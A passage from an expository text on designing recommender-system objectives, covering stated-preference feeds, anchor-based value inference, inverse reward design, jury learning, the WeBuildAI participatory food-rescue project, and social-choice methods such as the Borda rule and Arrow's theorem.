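The researchers then built a third feed for each person. They scored every tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political groups than the engagement feed.

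When the feed ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted, nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by their political opponents, and nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, and readers felt no better about their opponents than they did with the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues also tested a variant that added a value the participants hadn't chosen. It broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, instead of at random. This sharply reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

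The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A platform could search millions and might find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured reactions to single tweets rather than lasting changes of opinion.

### Learning from labels and surveys

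A platform cannot ask its users about every post, so it has to generalise from the answers it gets. The toxicity filter in the browser experiment was a classifier, like the clickbait detectors that Stray and colleagues described. Its developers trained it on a large set of comments that people had rated, using instructions that defined a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that might make somebody leave a discussion. It predicts what fraction of raters would call a new comment toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid everything that scored above 0.3, so a comment could be hidden even if most raters were predicted not to call it toxic. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would hide only comments that a majority were predicted to call toxic, without any change to the model. Researchers can also have a language model apply the labels, including labels for personal values. In the Twitter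 audit, GPT-4's labels led to broadly the same findings as the readers' own.

A recommender can learn what people value from a model trained on their survey answers. In 2021 YouTube said it asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how everyone else would have answered. Facebook described a similar practice in 2019, when it began asking people whether posts were worth their time and using the answers to predict which other posts would be.

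If a person has never answered a survey, the system has to predict their answers from the data it already records, which is mostly behaviour. The model learns how to interpret that behaviour from other people's survey answers, for instance that people who finish a certain kind of video tend to regret it. The ranking formula then combines the predicted answer with predicted likes and replies, so staff still have to choose how much weight to give it.

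Few people answer requests for feedback. Most of the MovieLens prompts went unanswered, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, which is a large part of why engagement still dominates ranking. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are more patient or more annoyed. YouTube tests its model by predicting answers kept out of the training data, but this test can't detect such a bias because everyone in it answered. A recommender rewarded for high predicted satisfaction could also, in principle, raise its score by changing what people want.

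### Inferring value from one trusted signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) describes a method that uses much less stated feedback. Milli and her colleagues treated value as psychologists treat intelligence or depression, as something that can't be observed directly but has observable effects. For each notification that Twitter sent to a user, a variable V equals 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. The objective is the probability that V equals 1, given everything the user did.

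To connect V to behaviour, the method needs one action whose meaning the designers are willing to assume. They call it the anchor. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. If A records whether the user pressed the button, and B is a pattern of other actions such as opening the notification and replying, then:

P(A, B) = P(B, V=1) × P(A | B, V=1) + P(B, V=0) × P(A | B, V=0)

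The left side is how often A and B occur together, which Twitter can count. The right side adds two terms, one for notifications people valued and one for those they didn't. Each term multiplies the probability that B occurs and the notification is of that kind by how often people press the button, or leave it alone, on notifications of that kind. The formula gives one equation for notifications where people pressed the button and another for those where they didn't. Twitter can solve these equations for the two unknowns, P(B, V=1) and P(B, V=0), as long as people press the button at different rates on valued and unvalued notifications.

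Suppose people opened and replied to 1,000 notifications and pressed "See less often" on two of them. Suppose also that they press it on 2% of the opened notifications they don't value, whether or not they reply. Two is 2% of 100, so they didn't value about 100 of the 1,000 notifications. A notification that someone opens and replies to therefore has about a 90% chance of being valued.

Twitter can't observe rates such as the 2%, so the researchers estimated them using two sets of old notifications, one that Twitter had sent at random and one that an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's, and they describe the procedure as a rough heuristic. The method therefore requires people to set a few assumptions by hand instead of a table of weights.

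The model was fitted to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. The estimated probability that a user valued an item was 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply. The model ranked a retweet above a reply, whereas Twitter's hand-set weights in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply and 1 for a retweet. The comparison is loose, because those weights applied to the main feed rather than notifications and may partly have corrected for how rare each action is.

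The model also captured combinations of behaviors that a weighted sum would miss. If a user opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, the probability that they valued the notification was 0.91. If they opened it from inside the app, the probability was only 0.64, presumably because they were already using Twitter.

The designers have to specify correctly which user actions lead to others. For example, people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. An earlier version of the model left out this link, so opening a notification counted as evidence that the user did *not* value it. The researchers noticed because the result was absurd, but they might have missed a subtler mistake. They checked that the final estimates were plausible and proposed comparing them with survey answers, but did not report doing so.

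### Treating the written objective as evidence

The objective a designer writes for a system can also serve as feedback. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that people write an objective with certain situations in mind, and that it may reveal little about what they want in others. Its method treats the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, and gives that evidence weight only in the situations the designer had considered.

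"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps without lava, and her objective gives lava no penalty. A robot that follows this objective literally may drive through lava on a new map. With inverse reward design, the robot looks for all the objectives that would have produced equally good behaviour on the original maps. Since those maps had no lava, an objective with a huge penalty for it fits the evidence as well as one with none. The robot then samples from the objectives that fit and chooses the route with the best worst-case score across the sample, so it goes round the lava.

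In simulations on small grids, the method greatly reduced how often the robot entered lava, even when the designer had given it no way to recognise lava. The method did worse when the designer's formula used a classifier's labels for the three familiar types of terrain instead of the raw sensor readings. It then had to find an objective on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the labels, as well as work out how uncertain to be about that objective. This weakness matters for recommenders because they commonly rely on classifiers in this way.

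Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test their method on a recommender, but Facebook's points system suggests how it might apply. A system that treated the formula as evidence of Zuckerberg's aim would have relied on the points for conversations between friends but been uncertain about those for long quarrels among strangers. The researchers concede that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and a similar recommender might rank every new format or unknown musician low. They suggest having the system ask the designer when it is uncertain, but it would still be learning the designer's values, which may differ from the users'.

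### Whose labels count?

Raters disagree about what is toxic, and a standard classifier learns the majority's opinion. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time. They also cite an earlier finding that a toxicity classifier's accuracy score falls from a near-perfect 0.95 to 0.73 when the test properly accounts for minority opinions.

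Jury learning predicts how each rater would score a new comment, based on the comment's text and the rater's demographic groups and past ratings. The operator then sets the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men, or four seats for whichever group a comment concerns. The software draws many juries that fit that makeup, averages the twelve predicted scores in each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

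Changing one panel member can reverse a decision. Suppose the predicted toxicity score for a comment is 1.6 for every woman and 0.5 for every man. A panel of six women and six men gives an average of 1.05, just above the cut-off of 1, so the comment counts as toxic. Replacing one woman with a man lowers the average to 0.96, and the comment no longer counts as toxic. The software can search for the smallest change to the panel's makeup that would reverse a decision, which shows the operator how much depends on the choice of panel.

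On the five-point scale, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81. Much of the gain therefore came from modeling people as individuals. The improvement was greatest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of Discord or Reddit communities to choose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. On average, their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters, which was 74% white, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. The choice of panel therefore changes outcomes, but this doesn't show that the new decisions are better.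 That depends on who ought to judge, which jury learning leaves to the operator. An operator who picks racist jurors gets a racist classifier, and a platform could blame an unpopular removal on "the jury".

The jurors never deliberate or hear an argument, and they don't know they are jurors. The participants in WeBuildAI, the project behind the food-delivery service, at least knew they were training models of their own judgement when they chose one option from each pair.

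### Cost and opacity

The toxicity dataset required about 538,000 ratings and covers only one value. An operator can build many juries from it without collecting more ratings, but only from groups with enough raters. Some moderators asked for jurors with combinations of race, gender and politics that weren't available in the pool, so the researchers had to drop those seats, about 4% of the total. Jury selection also requires a record of each rater's identity, which may include politics, disability or sexual orientation. Someone who obtained the data might be able to work out who the raters are.

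Learned values are harder to inspect than written ones. Facebook's staff could turn down a single term, downstream MSI, but a neural network that has learned "toxic" or "worth your time" has no such term, because what it has learned is spread over millions of numbers that mean little individually. Staff can test the network on examples and compare its errors across groups, but they can miss a value that nobody thinks to test for. Gordon and colleagues recommend that operators publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try other panels. An activist whose post had disappeared could then learn which groups the platform had consulted, but not what the simulated jurors objected to in the post.

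## What happens when stakeholders design the objective themselves?

Companies that learn from ratings or survey answers still decide what to ask and how to use the replies. In participatory design, the people a system affects share those decisions. The approach began in Scandinavia in the 1960s, where early projects supported trade unions so that employees could influence the technology in their workplaces. Researchers who study how people use computers later adopted it, typically running workshops where participants tell stories about their work and build mock-ups of a new system.

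### From consultation to shared control

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of participation. In consultation, designers informally ask people for their opinions. In involvement, people have more substantial chances to contribute to decisions. In participation, people guide the design process and may set its agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes.

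Recommender companies mostly stay near the bottom of this scale. Users can reject a change by ignoring the recommendations it produces in a test, but they have no way to propose one that the designers missed. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that this matters most for recommenders meant to do social good, because somebody has to decide what counts as good. Designers who decide alone may impose a goal that the community doesn't share. Boston had this problem with software for scheduling school start times. The developers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things residents cared about, and after protests the city didn't adopt the software.

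Ekstrand and colleagues propose an alternative in which designers and stakeholders first ask whether a recommender is needed at all. The two groups would then choose the objective, data and tests together, and keep reviewing the system after launch. Designers would still advise on what is technically possible, but they would no longer have the final word. Ekstrand and colleagues hypothesize that people would trust such a system more.

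Their own cases show how far practice is from the proposal. In one, researchers interviewed employees of Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world, about what would make its recommendations fair. The employees, some of whom worked more closely than others with lenders, borrowers or partner organisations, had widely varying ideas. The system's designers still had to turn these ideas into formulas, and could easily lose a nuance that an employee thought too obvious to mention. A later project on dating sites and social media tried to address this by taking draft fairness measures back to the people such systems recommend and encouraging them to write their own.

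In another case, researchers interviewed schoolteachers who were looking for non-fiction for their classes. The teachers complained that search engines often led them to texts behind paywalls. They wanted a tool that would match pupils' interests, filter by reading level and find free material that fitted the curriculum. Ekstrand and colleagues say that a participatory version would also have teachers help set the machine-learning objective and the measures of success. A teacher can judge from a single list whether the texts suit a class, but judging whether a system gives authors a fair share of attention takes statistics across many lists. Non-experts would need new tools to do this, and researchers have barely begun to build them.

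### A charity with a matching problem

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went much further and had stakeholders build the ranking formula. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. When a shop has surplus food that will soon expire, it calls the nonprofit. A dispatcher chooses a charity to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there.

On a busy day, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever charity was convenient or came to mind. As a result, 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time but can leave poorer areas with less. The staff wanted to spread the food more evenly but were unsure how much extra driving that was worth.

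The planned software would rank charities for each donation and show the dispatcher the top twelve. To set its objective, Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. In earlier interviews, stakeholders had described what they thought made an allocation fair. From the factors they mentioned most, the researchers kept those with reliable data:

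- the travel time from donor to charity
- the number of people the charity serves
- the poverty rate, the median income and the access to fresh food in the neighbourhood it serves
- the number of weeks since its last donation
- the number of donations it received in the past three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

The researchers left out each charity's address and type, because these might hint at its clients' race, gender or age and lead to biased answers.

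### Two ways to write down a judgement

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions on a computer. Each question described two imaginary charities and asked which should get the donation. A learning program then fitted a linear utility model to the answers. For a charity whose factors have the values x₁, x₂ and so on, the model computes:

Utility = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each β is a weight that the program estimates for that participant. Utility here means the benefit to society as the participant sees it, and not any personal gain. The model also allows for inconsistency. Each time the participant considers a charity, their impression of its utility varies randomly around the computed value, following a bell curve. If σ is the spread of that curve and Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability, then:

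P(participant chooses A over B) = Φ((utility of A − utility of B) / (σ√2))

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%, and it moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap between them grows. The program searches for the weights that best explain the participant's choices.

The table gives an invented example with three factors, each scaled from 0 to 1. Poverty has a weight of 5, and time since the last donation has a weight of 3.

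| Charity | Poverty | Time since last donation | Travel time | Utility if travel has weight −4 | Utility if travel has weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry in a poor district | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Shelter near the shop | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

With σ = 1, the model predicts that a participant who cares a lot about driving time will choose the shelter 58% of the time, while someone who gives driving time half as much weight will choose the pantry 78% of the time. These weights serve the same purpose as the points in Facebook's formula, but they come from the choices of someone the ranking affects.

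Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees. The linear model predicted participants' answers best, and it was the easiest to explain. But in a linear model, utility can only rise or fall steadily with each factor, so it couldn't represent the preferences of several participants who favored medium-sized charities over both small and large ones. A curved version could represent these preferences, but it was slightly less accurate overall, probably because each person had answered too few questions to fit the extra weights.

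In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They used printed cards and notes to assign points to different levels of each factor, then tested the rules on a few new pairs. For example, someone could give 20 points to any charity that had waited more than a month and none to the others. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models, since writing the rules had made some of them reconsider. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter.

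### Learned model or written rules?

Fifteen of the 23 participants completed all the individual sessions, and each then compared their two models without being told which was which. A researcher showed them graphs of both models and every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new questions. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rules.

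Averaged over the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers correctly, compared with 78% for the written rules. But results varied widely between participants. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, while the same person's rules scored 80%. The test favoured the learned models a little, because it used the same kind of question that had trained them. Many participants had also updated their learned model last, so it was closer to what they currently thought.

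Some who chose the learned model said it balanced the factors more subtly than their written rules, whose scores often jumped from one value to another. Four of the five who chose written rules said the rules handled the important factors better and left out the ones that didn't matter. Their learned models included patterns they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more weight to larger charities.

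The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his written rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers, so he saw a conflict between a rule and an answer as a reason to doubt the answer. Accuracy scores can't show which was right, because they are calculated by treating his answers as correct.

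The same person also expressed different values under the two methods. When one of the nonprofit's decision-makers compared pairs of charities, she thought of real deliveries and gave most weight to practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote rules, she favoured charities serving people with low incomes. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, though she liked that the written rules pushed her beyond her usual thinking. A recommender company that used only one of these methods would probably never notice that the other gave a different answer. This participant saw both and made the choice herself, but she chose the model closer to the dispatchers' existing habits, which the project was partly meant to change.

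### Counting the votes

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible charities. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method that gives m − k points to the option in position k of a ranking of m options. With three charities, the first charity in each ranking gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets none. The charity with the most total points comes first in the combined ranking.

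Lee and colleagues chose the voting rule because it is fairly simple and works well even when the models of people's preferences are imperfect. Other rules can produce different winners from the same rankings.

All but one participant thought a person's role should affect the weight of their vote. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They favoured the staff because they thought staff knew the whole operation. Nearly all participants, including the donors themselves, ranked donors last or tied for last. Donors have no part in the process once the food has left the building.

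The invented example below shows how much these shares can matter. For simplicity, everyone in a group votes the same way.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Youth club | Pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Youth club | Shelter |

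The shelter gets 46 × 2 + 24 + 19 = 135 points, the pantry gets (24 + 19 + 11) × 2 = 108 and the youth club gets 46 + 11 = 57. The shelter therefore wins. If each group had 25 votes, the pantry would win by 150 points to the shelter's 100. With the unequal shares, groups holding 54 of the 100 votes still rank the pantry first, but it loses because the staff rank it last. The Borda rule favours options that most voters find acceptable, so a majority's first choice can lose if everyone else dislikes it.

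The members of each group shared its votes equally. With all 23 models included, each of the three staff members had about 15 votes and each of the six donors had fewer than two. The participants had chosen this arrangement themselves, but it gave the nonprofit by far the largest say over an algorithm meant to let stakeholders share control.

Participants generally liked the Borda rule. Several called it democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word when explaining it. Their approval is weak evidence that it was the right rule, since three of them struggled to think of another. One said, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be."

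### A test on five months of donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the nonprofit had handled between March and August 2018. They compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of charities that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
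| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one charity gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to charity | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing charities at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but it would have ignored need and distance. The algorithm sent more food to poorer areas and also shortened the journeys, although the staff had feared that a fairer distribution would mean more driving. It could improve both because much of the earlier imbalance came from the dispatchers' habits and memory rather than from a careful trade-off.

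The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is, because the simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers faced. For instance, it checked whether a charity was open and took that type of food, but a real charity may have no room that day. The comparison also can't show how much the participation contributed, because the researchers compared the algorithm with overworked dispatchers and not with a formula that engineers had written quickly without stakeholders. Any formula that included distance, poverty and the date of the last donation might have done about as well.

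### Trust, and one volunteer who lost some

Another argument for participation is that it can improve how people see the algorithm and the organisation behind it. In interviews, all the participants said that the nonprofit's openness to different groups made both seem fairer. Eight felt more sympathy for the nonprofit, some because they had learned how hard its decisions were. Staff learned from the models that some employees favoured medium-sized charities while others favoured large ones, and that volunteers cared less about driving time than staff had assumed. One employee suspected that she had mostly been hearing from the volunteers who complained.

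Transparency, however, lowered one volunteer's trust in the nonprofit. When she saw the groups' average models, she noticed that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed. She also couldn't tell whether the others had put as much effort into their models as she had.

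These findings come from a small group of people who volunteered, received $10 an hour and mostly stayed for a year. There was no comparison group. One donor trusted the algorithm because he had got to know the researchers who built it. Such trust would be hard to reproduce on a platform with millions of users, most of whom would never meet an engineer or take part in a session.

### What the nonprofit put into use

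In 2019 the software had not yet been deployed. Lee and colleagues had connected it to the nonprofit's database and planned to test it in the field with more participants, including the charities' clients. Dispatchers later received a much simpler tool.

Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a feature called Suggested Nonprofits, which 412 Food Rescue and other organisations on the same software platform now use. It traces the feature to research with Lee and a colleague. When a dispatcher enters a donation, the software removes charities that are closed or can't take the food. It then ranks the rest, moving up those that are nearby or haven't received a donation recently. The account describes a hand-set rule and doesn't mention individual models or a vote. There is no sign that the system the 23 participants built ever chose where real food went.

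The two ranking factors it names, distance and time since the last donation, are the ones weighted most heavily in the staff's models. Donors, recipients and volunteers had tended to weigh most of the factors about equally, including poverty, income and access to food. The new tool doesn't use data on food insecurity. Food Rescue Hero explains that such data isn't available everywhere its partners work, so including it would help some more than others. That is a reasonable practical reason, and nothing suggests that the staff meant to overrule anyone. Still, the deployed ranking leaves out poverty, which one volunteer had worried the nonprofit cared too little about.

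The simpler tool may still have made the distribution fairer. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, Food Rescue Hero's director of partner success, writes that the quarter of sites receiving the fewest donations have doubled the number they receive since the launch. She gives no comparison group, and donations to sites picked out for unusually low numbers tend to rise somewhat anyway, as new sites become established and temporary problems pass. Ridge adds that dispatchers still make the decisions because they know things that aren't in the software, such as when a community centre's manager leaves to collect her daughter from school. The participants in 2019 had wanted a human to make the final decision for much the same reason.

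### Who was missing from the room

The eight participants who left early cited changes in their schedules or jobs. All three staff members completed the individual sessions, but only two of the six donors did. The final algorithm still included the models of those who left, so about a third of the voting models belonged to people who had never compared their models with written rules and approved the result. These models had predicted held-out answers fairly well, with an average accuracy of 82%, but the other participants' experience suggests that some of those who left would have changed their minds.

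Recruitment also narrowed the group. The nonprofit emailed its contacts, and the researchers replied to people in the order they got in touch, while trying to include different kinds of organisation. All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. Of the 16 who answered a background survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues say the racial makeup reflects that of volunteers and nonprofit staff in Pittsburgh, and they planned to recruit more people from minorities next time.

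The biggest omission was the people who eat the food. The researchers said they left them out because clients generally don't know how the food reaches the charity, the nonprofit had no contact details for them for privacy reasons, and some lack regular access to email or a phone. Charity staff spoke for them instead. The staff know their clients, but they also have their own interest in how many donations their charity gets. Clients might have raised something that wasn't among the factors, such as whether the food arrives when they can collect it.

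Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, found similar patterns when they examined recruitment in 37 AI projects, including this one. Researchers usually did the recruiting, and they mostly chose people who would use the system or label its data. Most participation took place while teams were building datasets or monitoring finished systems, so few participants would have had a say in the objective. Many teams didn't record how they found participants, which makes it hard to tell whom they missed.

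Kim and colleagues recommend building relationships with community groups before asking anything of them, and creating institutions to connect researchers with communities. Online sessions and flexible hours can also help people with little free time take part. Their evidence for what works is limited because they interviewed only five researchers, all from their own networks, and no community members. In the Pittsburgh project, two of the researchers had worked with the nonprofit before, and one volunteered regularly at shelters and food pantries. These ties helped the team gain access to the organisation but not to its clients, the people most affected.

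### When participation changes nothing

Critics call it "participation washing" when designers benefit at participants' expense and claim consent for decisions that were not made democratically. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviews 80 papers on participatory AI and reports interviews with 12 of their authors. Most projects asked stakeholders about a few narrow settings and left the important decisions to the designers. The interviewees often wanted to share more power but lacked the time or money. Many projects therefore relied on stand-ins, either people who spoke for a group or models that simulated one.

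Delgado and colleagues also discuss a criticism that applies directly to voting systems such as the one in Pittsburgh. People who can only rank options that experts have drawn up can't ask for anything else, and some scholars call this "pseudo-participation". Participants in Pittsburgh compared charities on eight factors that the researchers had selected. A participant who thought the nonprofit should hire drivers, so that distance would matter less, couldn't say so by answering pairwise questions.

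The criticism is only partly fair to Lee and colleagues. Their factors came from interviews with stakeholders, and the participants decided how to divide the votes. Each participant was represented by a model, but most had inspected, corrected and approved their own, unlike the raters in jury learning. The project seems closest to co-production in how it set the weights, and closer to consultation in how it chose the factors. When the nonprofit replaced the algorithm, the participants' work became advisory.

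To avoid this, an operator could say in advance which decisions participants will control and what would justify overruling them. Ekstrand and colleagues propose that stakeholders help decide whether a system is fit to launch and continue to review it afterwards. In Pittsburgh, such a group could have discussed whether to drop the poverty data or use it only where it was available. People should also be free to refuse. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, treats abstaining as a form of participation and cites a study of older adults who declined to take part in evaluations of new technology. A designer who counts only completed sessions would miss their views.

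### From one charity to a platform

The method would be harder to apply to a large feed. A person can think about eight factors at once, but X's published formula has about sixty weights, and many commercial models use inputs that mean nothing to a layperson. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would have to combine such inputs into a few that people can understand, and whoever did so would gain considerable influence over the result. Their software also took about five seconds to rank the charities for one donation, which is fine for a dispatcher but too slow for a feed.

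Participants might also vote for their own benefit. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely, because each model has only a small share of the vote and affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems right for any single donation, but over a year the manager of a small pantry could expect to gain from a model that always favours small charities. A publisher voting on the objective of a news feed would have a much stronger incentive. The project also didn't test what happens when stakeholders are deeply divided, since all the groups in Pittsburgh wanted food to go where the need was greater and disagreed mainly about how much each factor should count.

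Participation isn't always worth the effort. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can reasonably design an algorithm alone if everyone already agrees on the measure, as when the only aim is to shorten volunteers' journeys. They think direct participation is most justified where a service depends on people's trust and willingness to take part, or where a community already governs itself, as on Reddit. Ekstrand and colleagues also suggest starting with small systems, and they call for tools that would let communities adjust recommendations without writing code. For example, an artists' collective could commission a recommender to help clients find its members' work, and one group of stakeholders would already be involved.

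Commercial platforms have less reason to share control. 412 Food Rescue involved its stakeholders because its staff didn't know how to balance fairness against driving time, and because it couldn't run without the stakeholders' goodwill. A company that earns its revenue from engagement may lose some of that revenue if stakeholders choose a different objective. Ekstrand and colleagues recognise this conflict and don't claim to have resolved it. An outside panel that could only advise would probably have no more influence than the Facebook employees who wanted to cut downstream MSI further.

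## How can conflicting stakeholder values be combined?

The stakeholders of the Pittsburgh food charity largely shared an aim, but conflicts on a commercial service can be sharper. For example, a playlist slot that goes to a hit most listeners would enjoy can't also go to a song by a new artist who needs an audience.

Stakeholders' values sometimes conflict less than they seem to. Abdollahpouri reranked recommendations so that each user's list matched their past taste for popular or obscure items, and found that this helped both users and suppliers. When some stakeholders must lose out, the operator needs a rule for deciding which ones.

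### Weighted sums and minimum guarantees

Suppose a music service is choosing between three versions of its ranking. The figures are invented.

| Version | Listener satisfaction (out of 100) | Share of plays going to new artists |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 0% |
| Mixed | 79 | 10% |
| Discovery | 70 | 20% |

A weighted sum multiplies the new artists' percentage by a weight and adds the result to satisfaction. With a weight of 0.5, Hits wins with 90 points, against 84 for Mixed and 80 for Discovery. With a weight of 2, Discovery wins with 110 points. Mixed never wins, because it needs a weight above 1.1 to beat Hits and below 0.9 to beat Discovery. A manager who kept adjusting the weight would see the service switch directly between Hits and Discovery, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

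The service would choose Mixed if it used a minimum guarantee, or floor, such as picking the most satisfying version that gives new artists at least 10% of plays. This floor also rules out Hits, which can have the highest weighted sum even though it gives new artists no plays.

Lost satisfaction is easier to overlook with a floor than with a weight. This floor lowers satisfaction by 11 points, but it would rule out Hits whether the loss were 1 point or 50. To set a weight, somebody has to say how much satisfaction a new artist's exposure is worth. Some floors also can't be met together. A service can't give half its plays to new artists and 60% to songs in the local language if no new artist sings in that language.

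A floor also doesn't protect against harms that its metric leaves out. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2024) discusses a method by Patro and colleagues that guarantees every producer a minimum share of exposure and ensures that no user would much prefer someone else's recommendations to their own. Aird and colleagues point out that a user with unusual tastes could receive poor recommendations and still not want anyone else's, so the guarantee for users would not help them.

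Operators can use both rules, setting floors or outright bans to protect what nobody should be able to trade away and using weights for the rest. X's filter for Brazilian electoral law works as a ban, since a post it removes stays out of recommendations however high its predicted engagement.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Instead of setting weights or floors, an operator can ask stakeholders to rank the options and combine their rankings by vote, as the Pittsburgh project did with the Borda rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits what any such vote can achieve. With three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

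- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose a listener ranks a hit first, a debut second and a folk song third. A record label ranks the debut first, the folk song second and the hit third, and a public arts funder ranks the folk song first, the hit second and the debut third. Two of the three prefer the hit to the debut, two prefer the debut to the folk song, and two prefer the folk song to the hit, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

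The Borda rule fails the third. In the earlier example with unequal votes, the shelter beat the pantry by 135 points to 108, and the youth club came last. If the youth club closes and nobody changes their mind about the other two, the pantry wins by 54 to 46. This is awkward for a recommender because the candidates change with every visit. An item that nobody ranks first can decide which of two others wins, so whoever picks the candidates has some influence over the result.

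There are at least two ways to avoid the limits set by Arrow's theorem, which doesn't show that all rules are equally bad. The first is to use scores as well as rankings. A weighted sum of scores takes account of how strongly people feel, which a ranking leaves out, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But somebody then has to decide that a listener's 8 out of 10 means the same as an artist's, and people may exaggerate their scores to get their way.

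The second is to vote on questions where the options lie on a scale and each stakeholder prefers options closer to their own ideal. Suppose three stakeholders want new artists to get 5%, 10% and 30% of plays. Then 10% beats every other share in a majority vote, because the stakeholders who want 10% and 30% prefer it to any lower share, and those who want 5% and 10% prefer it to any higher share. Stakeholders are therefore more likely to reach a stable result by voting on a minimum share for new artists than by voting on the order of songs.

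### Fairness concerns that take turns

The microlending website Kiva has many loans to recommend and several ideas of fairness. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries, according to *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, by Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026). Its 2.1 million lenders provide the money and choose which loans to support. Promoting loans from countries that lenders neglect would compensate those borrowers for a disadvantage. Promoting large loans to cooperatives would reward loans that Kiva found productive in its own research, though lenders tend to avoid them because each contribution makes less difference. These two reasons for departing from lenders' existing preferences require different measurements.

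Aird, Farastu, Burke and their colleagues designed SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness–Dynamic) to handle several such concerns at once. It represents each concern as an agent, a small program with its own definition of fairness. The agent measures how fair recent recommendations have been by that definition, and it can rescore a list to make it fairer. When a lender arrives, the system allocates one or more agents to the visit, then combines their scores or rankings with those of the ordinary recommender.

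One way to allocate agents is by lottery, in which an agent's chance is proportional to:

(1 − recent fairness) × compatibility with this lender

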